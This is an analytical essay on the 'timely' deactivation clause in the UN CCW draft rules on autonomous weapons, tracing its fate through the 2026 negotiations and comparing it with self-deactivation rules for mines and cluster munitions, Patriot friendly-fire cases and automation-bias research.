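The clause sets no time limit for a "timely" stop and names no event that the stop must precede. A stop that takes thirty seconds is fast enough for an uncrewed boat ten miles from the nearest ship but too slow for an interceptor three seconds from an airliner. The clause could adopt the US directive's deadline for supervised weapons, which is before unacceptable damage occurs, but the standard would then depend on when somebody notices the problem. A manufacturer couldn't test for that without assuming how much warning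 the operator will have. The clause also doesn't establish whether having a way to stop the weapon is enough to give a person control over it.

"And/or" leaves the most room, because it allows a state to comply in any of three ways:

- It can fit a stop that an operator triggers.
- It can fit a built-in mechanism that needs no operator.
- It can fit both.

The munition tracking the weather radar would satisfy the clause if it destroyed itself after an hour, even if it had no receiver and could hit the radar before then without anyone being able to stop it. A munition with a radio stop and no timer would also satisfy the clause, even if an enemy jammed the radio for the whole flight.

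The "and/or" wording is defensible because it lets each state choose the method that suits each weapon. A strict "and" would require every munition to carry a receiver, including the types that now need no contact after launch and so cannot be stopped by an enemy's forged order. A strict "or" might discourage designers from combining the two methods. "And/or" was also probably the easiest wording for states with very different arsenals to accept. However, it allows two governments to comply while building weapons that have no stopping method in common.

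The clause also does not specify who deactivates the weapon, what state it should end up in or how reliably the stop must work. Suspending all attacks and destroying the weapon might both count as deactivation. States have some further freedom because the list's opening words say they should ensure human control through these measures "inter alia", or among other things. The draft had no legal force, and the experts had marked it as provisional until they agreed on everything.

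### Following the clause to September 2026

The chair issued a new version on 5 June 2026 and put the same text into a draft final report on 7 July, according to the United Nations' machine-made transcript of his remarks to delegations on 31 August. On 11 August he circulated further suggestions without formally revising the draft. Numbered paragraphs have replaced the roman numerals, which makes it harder to track individual clauses across versions.

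The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) shows that the July draft listed four measures for human judgement and control, in paragraph 36(a) to (d). The December draft had five. The dropped measure would have kept autonomous weapons within a defined perimeter and restricted them to military objects. The ICRC wanted to restore part of it by limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships.

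Paragraph 36 still included deactivation on 1 September. In a statement to the experts that day, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Human Rights Watch listed four components of the paragraph that it wanted states to retain, including the ability to "deactivate or neutralize" the weapon. This is a paraphrase, so it doesn't show whether "timely" and "and/or" were still in the text.

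Two days later the chair presented his revised draft. He had split one of the measures in two, so each later measure moved down a letter, and his summary of the changes did not mention deactivation. He also announced that delegations would discuss paragraphs 34 to 37 in an informal session that evening. Those paragraphs included the list of human-control measures, so some of the bargaining that decided what happened to the clause took place off the record.

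| Version | Human-control measures | Deactivation |
|---|---|---|
| 18 December 2025 | Part III, paragraph 7, A to E | 7D |
| July 2026 | Paragraph 36, (a) to (d) | In paragraph 36, probably at (d) |
| 3 September 2026 | Paragraph 37, with mission parameters at D | Probably E, if still there |
| 4 September 2026, before adoption | Paragraph 36, with mission parameters at D | Probably E, if still there |
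| Adopted report | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |

The entries marked "probably" depend on the measures having stayed in their December order, where deactivation came directly after the rule that a weapon may not significantly change its own mission parameters. Turkey placed that rule at 36D in its statement on the last day.

The experts adopted their report later that night. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported shortly afterwards that the text was not yet public. Searches found no copy of the adopted report, so it is unconfirmed whether it kept the deactivation clause, and in what wording.

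### What the United States and Russia had removed

The last day was a bad one for the draft's safeguards. US and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the document, The Washington Post reported, as IANS relayed. By the Post's account, the two delegations removed:

- the requirement that autonomous weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner;
- a provision on ethical considerations in their use;
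- a requirement that humans review military targets identified by AI before an attack.

Human Rights Watch separately said that the final report no longer referred to the design and development of these weapons, or to explainability and traceability, meaning the ability to work out afterwards how a system reached a decision. It also said the legal framework had narrowed from international law in general to IHL alone. The Post relied on three people familiar with the closed talks and on documents it had reviewed. The US State Department, the Russian Foreign Ministry and the United Nations did not respond to the Post's questions.

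Deactivation is not on either list. This is some evidence that the clause survived, though journalists and campaigners tend to report the losses they consider most serious and could have left out a smaller one. The chair provided a little more evidence the following week when he told a preparatory meeting, according to a machine-made United Nations transcript, that the adopted elements still specified how states exercise control and human judgement. But the negotiators had been willing to cut the words on ethical considerations, which were in the same list as deactivation in the December draft. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had introduced changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental.

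The clause probably survived in some form, but deletions elsewhere may have removed much of its value. Under the December text, states had to take the listed measures into account in the "design, development, and use" of a weapon. If "design" and "development" were deleted, as the account by Human Rights Watch suggests, the text now addresses deactivation mainly when armed forces use a weapon, which is too late to add a receiver to a munition built without one.

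The deletion of "reliable" affects the emergency stop less directly. In the July draft, that requirement was about how the weapon operates and functions, and the December draft had not contained it. A lawyer might have stretched it to cover the emergency stop, since a weapon that fails to respond to one stop order in four is hardly reliable. Without it, the publicly known parts of the text do not require any particular success rate for the stop.

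The dispute had been building since the March session, when the United States refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead (Varella, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). The difference matters for an emergency stop because a commander can show care and good faith before launching a munition that nobody can reach afterwards, but it is much harder to claim control over that munition after launch.

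### The Review Conference of November 2026

The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons took up the experts' report at their Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 November to the early hours of 21 November. During its new two-year mandate, the expert group is to recommend whether the instrument it develops should be a binding protocol, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). After some delegations objected to the word "negotiate" in the mandate, the conference settled on "develop", as Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reported. The same article, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, named the United States and Russia as opponents of binding rules.

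Russia had explained in September that it regards existing IHL as fully applicable to weapons that use AI and sees no convincing case for additional preventive restrictions. It also argued that autonomous weapons have big advantages that could reduce the harm of war. The United States has long made similar arguments, including that greater precision may spare civilians. This reasoning has some merit when applied to deactivation, since a munition that can break off an attack is better for civilians than a shell that can't. But that is a reason to build weapons with this ability, and it doesn't justify making the ability optional.

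Turkey's objections were more about sovereignty and industry. It wanted the text to remain a record of where states agree, not become a step towards a binding instrument. It also said that references to control should not mean constant human control in every phase of a weapon's use, and that nothing in the report should require states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. This last point could become an obstacle to a common deactivation standard, since a state that wants to check whether a rival's emergency stop works may well ask to see the code.

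Supporters of a treaty don't accept that existing law is enough. Austria warned that without clear common rules, a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine international law, and it doubted that more discussion would settle the remaining issues. Pakistan argued in March that safeguards should be judged by whether they meet the needs of this century, not by whether their wording already appears in IHL. This is a fairly direct reply to the United States and Turkey, because diplomats in 1977 had no reason to write a rule requiring weapons to have a stop mechanism.

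Belgium made a more practical case at the close of the March session. According to the machine-generated United Nations transcript, its delegate said that commanders want a clear framework because they will be held accountable when something goes wrong, and that arms manufacturers and developers want guidance to reduce their own legal risk. An engineer deciding whether to add a second receiver might welcome a rule that competitors also had to follow.

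Campaigners were mainly worried about delay. Before the conference, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol before the weapons "become entrenched in military practice". Delay matters especially for emergency stops, because they are cheap to include in a new design but expensive to add to thousands of finished munitions. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, was more positive, stressing that a binding instrument was still possible.

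According to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, over 70 states were ready by August to negotiate on the basis of the draft elements. They included 66 of the convention's 128 parties, just over half. During the conference, the coalition counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding instrument (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). In October, 163 states had backed a resolution in a committee of the UN General Assembly that called for negotiations on an instrument, though not all of them necessarily wanted a binding one.

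But the convention works by consensus, so one determined government can block them all. Human Rights Watch blamed years of stalemate largely on states that had exploited the consensus rule. The rule can also be defended, because a deactivation standard that excluded the states that build most of the weapons would not stop many of those weapons. China and the United Kingdom both welcomed the experts' report in September and wanted the work to continue by consensus, but neither committed to a treaty at that meeting.

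Making the instrument binding could change "should ensure" to "shall ensure", but would not by itself define "timely" or determine which kind of stop a weapon needs. Russia wants each state to choose its own methods of human control. If that position prevails, even a binding protocol may not specify a response time, a signal or a required success rate.

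## Weapons that switch themselves off

States have already agreed on deadlines and success rates for stopping weapons, but only for weapons much simpler than a drone. A timer, a broken mooring or a flat battery leaves these weapons unable to explode, without anyone giving an order. The first treaty to require this dates from 1907. The Geneva clause on deactivation takes its three "self-" terms from another such treaty, which states adopted in 1996.

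### One hour at sea

A contact mine explodes when a ship touches it, whether that ship is a cruiser or a ferry. In *Hague Convention VIII relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907), governments conceded that they could not yet ban such mines and tried instead to give peaceful shipping some protection. Article 1 sets three conditions:

- An unanchored mine must become harmless at most an hour after the person who laid it "ceases to control" it.
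- An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose from its mooring.
- A torpedo must become harmless once it has missed its mark.

Some weapons switch themselves off after a set time, others when they change location, and others after a failed attack. Designers can limit a drone in much the same ways, by time, area and number of attacks.

The convention did not define "harmless" or set a maximum failure rate for the mines. States without suitable mines promised only to convert their stock "as soon as possible". The rules also applied only if every country fighting in a war had joined, so one country outside the convention released all the others from it. A later legal study, *Hague Convention VIII Relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines*, concludes that the convention has never strictly applied in any war since 1907, although it influenced customary law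 on sea mines.

The phrase "ceases to control" would be ambiguous in a rule for uncrewed boats. If control ends at launch, the boat would have to switch itself off within an hour of that. If control lasts as long as its operators can reach it by radio, the hour might not begin for weeks. A modern version of the rule would have to define when control ends.

### Ten thousand landmines

The CCW's rules on landmines, *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), use definitions and numbers where the Hague text has only "harmless". They cover mines on land and exclude anti-ship mines. The protocol defines three mechanisms, all of them automatic:

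- Self-destruction destroys the munition, using a device that is either built in or attached from outside.
- Self-neutralisation uses a built-in device to make the munition inoperable.
- Self-deactivation makes the munition inoperable through the irreversible exhaustion of an essential component, such as a battery.

Self-neutralisation and self-deactivation leave the explosive in the ground, where someone still has to clear it. But self-deactivation is much more reliable than self-destruction, which needs a working timer and detonator. A self-deactivating mine shuts down when its battery runs out, which happens even if other parts have broken. This works only if the mine can't explode without the battery.

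The protocol's Technical Annex sets limits for anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter. At most 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine also needs a self-deactivating back-up, so that at most one in 1,000 still functions as a mine after 120 days. Hand-laid anti-personnel mines must meet the same standard unless soldiers fence and guard the area. For scattered anti-vehicle mines, the protocol requires built-in mechanisms only "to the extent feasible" and gives no percentages.

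If an army scatters 10,000 of these anti-personnel mines, up to 1,000 may remain after 30 days but only 10 may still work after 120. The back-up therefore has to disable at least 990 of the 1,000, which means that it may fail in at most 1% of the remaining cases:

0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001

If the two mechanisms fail independently, a manufacturer can test the back-up separately and check that it fails no more than 1% of the time. But as with duplicate stop circuits, a shared defect can disable both. If that happens in 1% of mines, 100 of the 10,000 are still live after 120 days, ten times the limit, even if the mechanisms never fail for any other reason.

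A dead battery would disable an emergency-stop circuit that has to act on an order, but it makes a mine safer if the mine's fuze needs electricity to fire.

The annex does not limit how many mines may be live during the first month. All 10,000 may be live on day 29, and 1,000 of them may stay live for most of the next 90 days.

### What clearance teams found in Kuwait

The United States scattered about 118,000 self-destructing mines in the 1991 Gulf War. Their settings were much stricter than the protocol's later limit. According to GAO's *Military Operations* (2002), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, crews could set most types to self-destruct after 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days, and the batteries were supposed to run down within 120 days. The US Department of Defense claimed that 99.99% self-destructed as intended. It based this on proving-ground tests of nearly 67,000 mines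 over 14 years, which left no live mines.

At that rate, the war should have left about 12 duds from 118,000 mines. A contractor that cleared one of seven sectors of the Kuwaiti battlefield reported finding 1,977. The Army's field manual gave a higher rate of self-destruct failure than the department did, 2% to 5%, which would mean between 2,360 and 5,900 duds. The contractor's count is much more consistent with the manual's rate.

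The Department of Defense told the auditors that the contractor's data were unreliable. Its best evidence was that the contractor had reported 746 duds of one anti-tank type when US forces had fired only 432, which clearly points to a misidentification or miscount. But excluding all 746 still leaves 1,231 duds, about a hundred times the expected number. GAO noted that the department had offered no alternative data. Kuwait had also paid the contractor by the area cleared, so the contractor had no financial reason to inflate the count.

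The count can't be turned into a failure rate, because it doesn't include the number of mines that landed in that sector. It is also weak evidence about the back-up. Clearance was still going on in late 1992, long after the batteries should have died, so many of the duds may no longer have worked as mines. The contractor's former staff said they had treated the duds as hazardous anyway.

The proving-ground tests were large enough. If none of 67,000 mines stays live, the true failure rate under the same conditions is very probably below one in 20,000. Either real use differed from the tests in ways that affected the failure rate, or the Kuwaiti count was wrong by a factor of a hundred, which is hard to believe.

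### Why the Ottawa Convention makes no exception

The 1997 Ottawa Convention bans all anti-personnel mines, including those that destroy themselves. According to the U.S. *Senate Executive Report 105-21*, the U.S. military wanted to keep "smart" self-deactivating mines to stop enemy soldiers from clearing anti-tank minefields on foot. At the final talks in Oslo, U.S. negotiators proposed exempting anti-personnel mines in systems that combined them with anti-tank mines, but other delegations refused. Maslen and Herby (1998), who were both in the Red Cross delegation, recount this in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines*.

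Supporters of an exception argue that mines do much of their harm after a war, so mines that soon stop working should do far less. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative US think tank, has made this case, presenting self-destructing mines as a way to protect civilians while preserving US military capabilities.

A rough calculation supports the argument, provided that the back-up works. Suppose that an ordinary mine stays live for 30 years, or 10,950 days, and that a smart mine destroys itself after 15 days 95% of the time. If the other 5% also stayed live for 30 years, the average smart mine would be dangerous for

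0.95 × 15 + 0.05 × 10,950 ≈ 562 days.

The failures account for nearly all of that average. If a dying battery disables them after 120 days, the average falls to about 20 days. This is a large improvement on 30 years, and opponents of an exception needed a good answer to it.

One objection to self-deactivating mines is that they can still injure a child who steps on one before the timer runs out. Australia proposed exempting mines whose effects could be limited to combatants. Delegations rejected this, partly because they didn't believe any such mine existed or was under development.

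When a state asked to be able to use mines in "exceptional circumstances", the others felt that this would undermine the whole convention. African countries made up about a third of the full participants, and the Acronym Institute reported that they insisted on an immediate and unambiguous ban. The Arms Control Association reported that the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, was proud that the treaty had "no exceptions and no loopholes".

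A total ban is also easier to check. Anyone who finds a newly laid anti-personnel mine has evidence of a violation, whereas a rule that allowed smart mines would require someone to examine the mine's fuze and perhaps test thousands of similar mines.

The voting rules also helped produce a strict text. Only states that had endorsed a declaration in favour of a comprehensive ban could vote in Oslo, and they could decide by a two-thirds majority if consensus failed. The CCW, which required consensus, had produced the weaker protocol a year earlier. But because the Oslo text was strict, the United States, China and Russia did not sign it.

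The United States itself was not firmly committed to smart mines. President Clinton ordered the Pentagon to develop alternatives so that the country could stop using them by 2003, according to DVIDS's *U.S. Will Not Sign Land Mine Ban*, a US military news report. Under a later policy, the United States went back to developing smart mines. Some US commanders in the Gulf War had been reluctant to use any mines where their own troops might have to pass.

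### A self-destruct device that hardly anyone had tested

Self-destruction came up again when states negotiated a ban on cluster munitions, which scatter bomblets over a wide area. Bomblets that fail to explode can kill people years later. Some makers claimed failure rates of 2% to 5%, while clearance specialists often reported 10% to 30%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2014). Several governments wanted to exempt bomblets with a self-destruct device, which they expected to bring the rate below 1%.

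Their main example was the Israeli M85, a bomblet with a mechanical fuze and a back-up meant to explode it if the fuze fails on impact. *M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) compared the bomblet's performance in Norwegian tests with the unexploded ones left in Lebanon after Israel's 2006 war there.

In the tests, gunners fired 9,408 bomblets onto hard gravel. They left 104 duds, a failure rate of 1.11%. The main fuze worked so well on this surface that the self-destruct device came into play only 35 times, and it failed in 9 of them, about one in four. Without the device there would have been 130 duds, or 1.38%, so it lowered the failure rate by about a quarter of a percentage point. Impact fuzes fail more often on snow or mud, so the number of duds there would depend much more on how reliably the self-destruct device works.

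The other 95 duds had never armed, and the device works only in an armed bomblet. It was a back-up for the fuze but relied on the same arming sequence, so a bent part or a torn ribbon could disable both. The researchers also found that forces comparable to rough handling could arm and detonate unarmed duds.

In Lebanon, the researchers examined six sites in detail and could establish failure rates at three, of at least 9.6%, 11.5% and 12.2%. The sample is small, and the survey covered only places where people had reported duds, which probably raised the rates. But the researchers left out shells that had failed to open properly, and the conditions were favourable, with mostly hard ground and gunners under little stress. Norwegian People's Aid, which clears cluster munitions and opposes their use, published the study, although one author was the chief scientist of Norway's military research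 institute. Even if the true average were half the measured one, it would be about five times the promised 1%.

### The exception for weapons that find one target each

The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions did not exempt bomblets just because they had a self-destruct device. Under Article 2(2)(c), which a British law reproduces in *Definition of cluster munition and related terms* (2010), a weapon escapes the ban only if it has all of the following characteristics:

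- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
- Each is designed to "detect and engage a single target object".
- Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
- Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

The M85 was nowhere near qualifying, since it weighed 292 grams and the shells that Israel fired into Lebanon carried 49 of them.

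An inspector can count and weigh the submunitions using one sample. The convention sets no maximum failure rate or deadline for the two electronic mechanisms. This avoids the problem King and colleagues had raised, that nobody could reliably verify a 1% limit, but an unreliable device might also satisfy the text.

The third condition is the most relevant to autonomous weapons. A submunition that finds a vehicle with its own sensors and attacks it without an operator's help may well be a small autonomous weapon. In effect, the negotiators accepted such submunitions if there were few of them and each attacked only one object and had two built-in ways to disable itself. The negotiators were defining cluster munitions, not deciding whether machines should select targets, but these requirements are probably the closest that existing treaty law comes to a package of built-in limits for an autonomous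 weapon.

Lithuania has since left the convention. Norwegian People's Aid reissued the M85 study in September 2025, and its *Notice of Re-release* (2025) rejected claims that newer self-destruct mechanisms had solved the problem. At a hypothetical failure rate of 10%, it noted, 500 missiles with one warhead each would leave 50 duds, while 500 missiles with 950 bomblets each would leave 47,500. The number of failures would grow in the same way for an army that buys cheap drones by the hundred thousand.

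### Limits on time, area and number of attacks

Before launching an autonomous weapon, a crew could set when its permission to attack ends, where it may attack and how many times. On reaching any of these limits, the weapon would disarm its warhead and then land, return or destroy itself.

A weapon that switches itself off doesn't need a stop order, so there is no order for an enemy to jam. It also needs no secret key, so there is nothing to steal or forge. Of the six steps in an ordinary emergency stop, the weapon only has to complete the last, reaching the safe state. If each step works 95% of the time, as in the earlier illustration, the chance of success rises from about 74% to 95%. These advantages do not all apply equally to the three kinds of limit.

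A time limit needs only a clock and a switch. An enemy who learns the setting can't use it to shut the weapon down early, but he can wait, for instance by keeping his radars off until the limit passes. Crews can also set the wrong time. King and colleagues listed the fuze timer that gunners must set on cluster shells as an extra source of human error, and a drone operator could similarly type 400 minutes instead of 40.

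An area limit can reduce the danger more. A drone that flies at 100 kilometres an hour for 40 minutes can travel about 67 kilometres from its launch point in any direction, so it can reach roughly 14,000 square kilometres. A boundary with a radius of five kilometres cuts this to about 79 square kilometres, less than 1% of the area.

But the drone has to track its own position. If it relies on satellite navigation, an enemy may be able to jam the signal or send a false one, and any error in position shifts the effective boundary by the same amount. Onboard motion sensors need no outside signal, but their errors build up. If the error grew to 1% of the distance flown, a drone's position estimate would be off by about 670 metres after 67 kilometres, enough to confuse one side of a small town with the other. A cautious designer would make the drone stop attacking once it could no longer confirm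 that it was inside the boundary.

A limit on the number of attacks changes nothing for a loitering munition, which destroys itself in its first attack. It matters more for an uncrewed boat that carries several missiles. For an air-defence battery it could be disastrous, because an enemy could send ten cheap decoys to use up a limit of ten and then attack with real missiles. A supervised battery can avoid this if its crew can raise the limit on the spot.

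A limit of one attack per drone still allows a swarm of fifty drones to make fifty attacks. To limit the swarm to five, either the drones must keep a shared count by radio or the crew must arm only five of them before launch. Arming only five is cruder but more dependable, because jamming could disrupt the shared count.

All three limits cap the damage a mistake can do, but they don't stop a mistaken attack that falls within them. The munition tracking the weather radar is within its hour and its area and has not attacked anything yet, so every limit allows the attack. If permission to attack lapsed unless the crew kept renewing it by radio, the crew could stop the weapon sooner, but the weapon would again depend on the radio.

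### Thirty days and forty minutes

The 30-day figure for mines can't simply be applied to a drone whose whole flight lasts forty minutes. A mine stays in one place, and its timer matters most after the soldiers have left. A drone's battery would run out long before a 30-day limit took effect, and a 40-minute limit would add nothing because the battery ends the flight by then anyway.

A time limit is useful only if it is shorter than the flight. If the crew allows attacks for only the first 25 minutes of a 40-minute flight, it gives up 15 minutes, or 37.5% of the time. If mistakes are equally likely at every moment, the limit prevents 37.5% of them, but it also prevents about the same share of correct attacks, because it stops all attacks after 25 minutes. The trade-off is better if mistakes become more likely as the flight goes on, perhaps because the navigation drifts or because civilians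 have moved since the crew last looked.

The mine rules fit the drone better after it has crashed without exploding, because it is then a dud whose warhead should go dead by itself. The protocol's percentages would still make sense. Of 10,000 such drones, at most 1,000 could remain live at the first deadline and at most 10 at the second. But the deadlines should be far shorter, because a 30-day timer doesn't protect a farmer who finds the wreck the next morning. If the fuze needs current from its own small battery, that battery could run flat within a few hours of launch, but a spring-loaded fuze that needs no current could stay dangerous for years.

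An uncrewed boat that patrols for a month is much more like the mine. If its operators set a 48-hour limit on attacks and launch it the day before a ceasefire, it can threaten ships for only about one day of the ceasefire, even if nobody can reach it by radio. A time limit helps much less with the drone in flight. If the drone selects the wrong target in its twentieth minute and dives in its twenty-first, only a limit of about twenty minutes or less would prevent the attack, and the operators would have to set that limit before launch, without knowing that anything would go wrong.

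## Whether a human can stop an attack in time

A stop is timely if it takes effect before the harm does. Four things take time: a person has to notice the problem and decide to act, the order has to travel, and the weapon has to carry it out. The stop works only if

notice + decide + transmit + execute < time left before harm.

The Geneva draft calls for "timely" deactivation without setting a time limit, but every part of the delay can be measured in seconds. Manufacturers can test how quickly the radio and the weapon respond, and armies can run exercises to measure how long their operators take to notice and decide.

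### Eleven seconds against seven and a half

Suppose the loitering munition tracking the weather radar begins its dive 600 metres from the target at 80 metres a second. It hits after 600 ÷ 80 = 7.5 seconds. The operator gets the first sign of trouble when the dive begins, takes 5 seconds to notice what the munition is diving at and needs 4 more to decide. The order takes 1 second to arrive, and the munition takes 1 second to cut the current to its fuze:

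5 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 11 seconds.

The stop comes 3.5 seconds too late. These assumed times are fairly generous, since the operator is already watching the right munition and doesn't ask a superior. A jammed link could make the third time much longer.

In 11 seconds the munition covers 11 × 80 = 880 metres. The operator therefore needs the warning while it is still at least 880 metres from the target, and after that nobody can promise to stop it. Several changes could help:

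| Change | Time left | Time needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 s | 11 s | 3.5 s too late |
| Warning comes 4 s before the dive | 11.5 s | 11 s | 0.5 s to spare |
| Munition dives at 50 m/s | 12 s | 11 s | 1 s to spare |
| Dive begins 1,000 m away | 12.5 s | 11 s | 1.5 s to spare |
| Radio and fuze respond instantly | 7.5 s | 9 s | 1.5 s too late |

Better electronics would not let the operator stop this attack in time, because the operator alone takes 9 seconds and only 7.5 are available. Slowing the munition, or having it circle for four more seconds after picking a target, would work, but a slower munition is easier to shoot down and the extra circling gives a real enemy more time to move.

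Any promise that an operator can stop an attack also has to allow for slow reactions. If 11 seconds is only the average, about half of all stops take longer. If the total time follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 seconds, the operator needs about 16 seconds to succeed 95% of the time, which moves the latest safe point out to nearly 1,300 metres. With only 7.5 seconds, about one stop in eight would still succeed, so a late order is worth sending, but nobody should rely on it.

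How late a human can stop an attack also depends on the safe state the munition must reach. Cutting the current to the fuze takes a second, but the munition still hits the radar at 80 metres a second. Making it miss takes longer. If it can accelerate sideways at 20 metres per second squared, it moves 10 metres off course in one second and 40 metres in two. Each extra second moves the last point at which the attack can be stopped another 80 metres away from the radar.

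A designer could remove the need to stop an attack in time by making the munition wait for a person's approval before it dives. If the operator responded too slowly, the army would miss a target, but the munition would not destroy a town's weather radar. However, a munition that needs approval for every target is no longer autonomous, and some defensive weapons must fire before a person could approve the shot.

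### Two friendly aircraft in 2003

In *Patriot Wars*, the US Army psychologist Hawley (2017) explains that the Patriot air-defence system has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. Operators can also abort a missile in flight. Even so, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen.

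The first was a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait on 22 March. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. Their identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment queried the aircraft electronically and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired.

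That minute was more than five times the 11 seconds in the munition example, but the crew had little reason to hold fire. Patriot's control station shows operators the computers' conclusions as icons, according to MIT Technology Review. The icon for the Tornado was wrong. The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were broad enough to fit a descending jet, and the Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit didn't display. The crew also lacked a wider picture of the airspace because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

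The crew could have declined to fire, and waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the system would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The British inquiry listed this training among the contributory factors, along with the computer's criteria, the rules of engagement and the battery's isolation. US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had followed existing procedures, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

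After this loss, commanders kept the launchers on standby as a safeguard, so that a battery in automatic mode couldn't fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. On 2 April the system displayed a ballistic missile that didn't exist, an error Hawley attributes to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered the launchers to ready. He meant only to prepare, but he didn't know or didn't remember that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

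Central Command gave a different account, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). It said operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile, and each report made the other operators more confident. The command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. If this account is right, adding people to the decision didn't help, because they all made the same mistake. In Hawley's account, the second safeguard failed because one person misunderstood what his order would do.

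Neither account gives the time available in seconds. An Army board thought there had been enough evidence to abort the engagement after launch and recommended reprimanding the tactical director. Hawley considered this unfair hindsight and doubted that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged an F/A-18. Central Command decided against disciplinary action.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, since none of the nine Iraqi missiles it engaged caused any damage. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days. If the computer had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its warnings would have been wrong. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley,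 2007) reports that 2 of the 11 engagements by US units were of friendly aircraft.

The board found the largely automatic protocol poorly suited to these conditions and called for more operator control. More human control also has drawbacks. After the second loss, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often leave too little time to get approval, so according to Hawley the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war, though luckily no more missiles came.

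The decision to stop can take far longer than four seconds even when people fire the weapon. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at US Navy jets over the Red Sea. One missile hit a jet, whose crew ejected, and the other narrowly missed a second jet. The sailors on watch didn't know that the ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system wasn't working, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, but the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. A munition flying at 80 metres a second covers 24 kilometres in five minutes.

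### How readily people accept a machine's judgement

The general who asked for Hawley's study of the Patriot losses described the operators' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Under those conditions, operators may follow whatever the machine recommends. Psychologists call over-reliance on automated judgements automation bias.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested how advice affected aircraft identification by 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually received advice that the researchers said came from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some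 university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation in 3.9% of trials, and members of the public did so in 9.0%. These figures understate how often people followed wrong advice, because the AI was right in many of the trials. Looking only at wrong advice and adjusting for differences such as age and skill at the task, the researchers estimated that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%.

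This result is only partly encouraging for armies that want people to supervise weapons. The cadets were volunteers in no danger, and they formed their own opinion before they learned the machine's answer. A weapon's supervisor usually sees the machine's choice first and has to find a reason to object. The experiment also couldn't measure the errors that matter most for an emergency stop, which are errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the machine raises no alarm. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado made close to the opposite mistake by acting on a false alarm from their machine.

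People may supervise a weapon less well as it becomes more reliable. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found more automation-bias errors when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An operator who has watched a munition select the correct target 500 times will probably check the next target less carefully.

People also reject good advice. Cadets did so in 44.4% of trials and members of the public in 45.1%, though some may have just trusted their first answer. A supervisor who did the same would call off many justified attacks. Rejecting correct information can also kill people. In 1988 the combat system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected this and shot it down. Training operators only to distrust the machine could therefore also lead to deaths.

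### One supervisor and fifty drones

An operator who checks fifty drones in turn, for two seconds each, sees each drone once every 100 seconds. A 7.5-second dive would start and end between two checks about nine times in ten. The software could alert the operator when a drone picks a target, but this helps only if the alert includes enough information for the operator to recognize a wrong target. If ten drones pick targets at once, the operator also has to decide which alert to read first.

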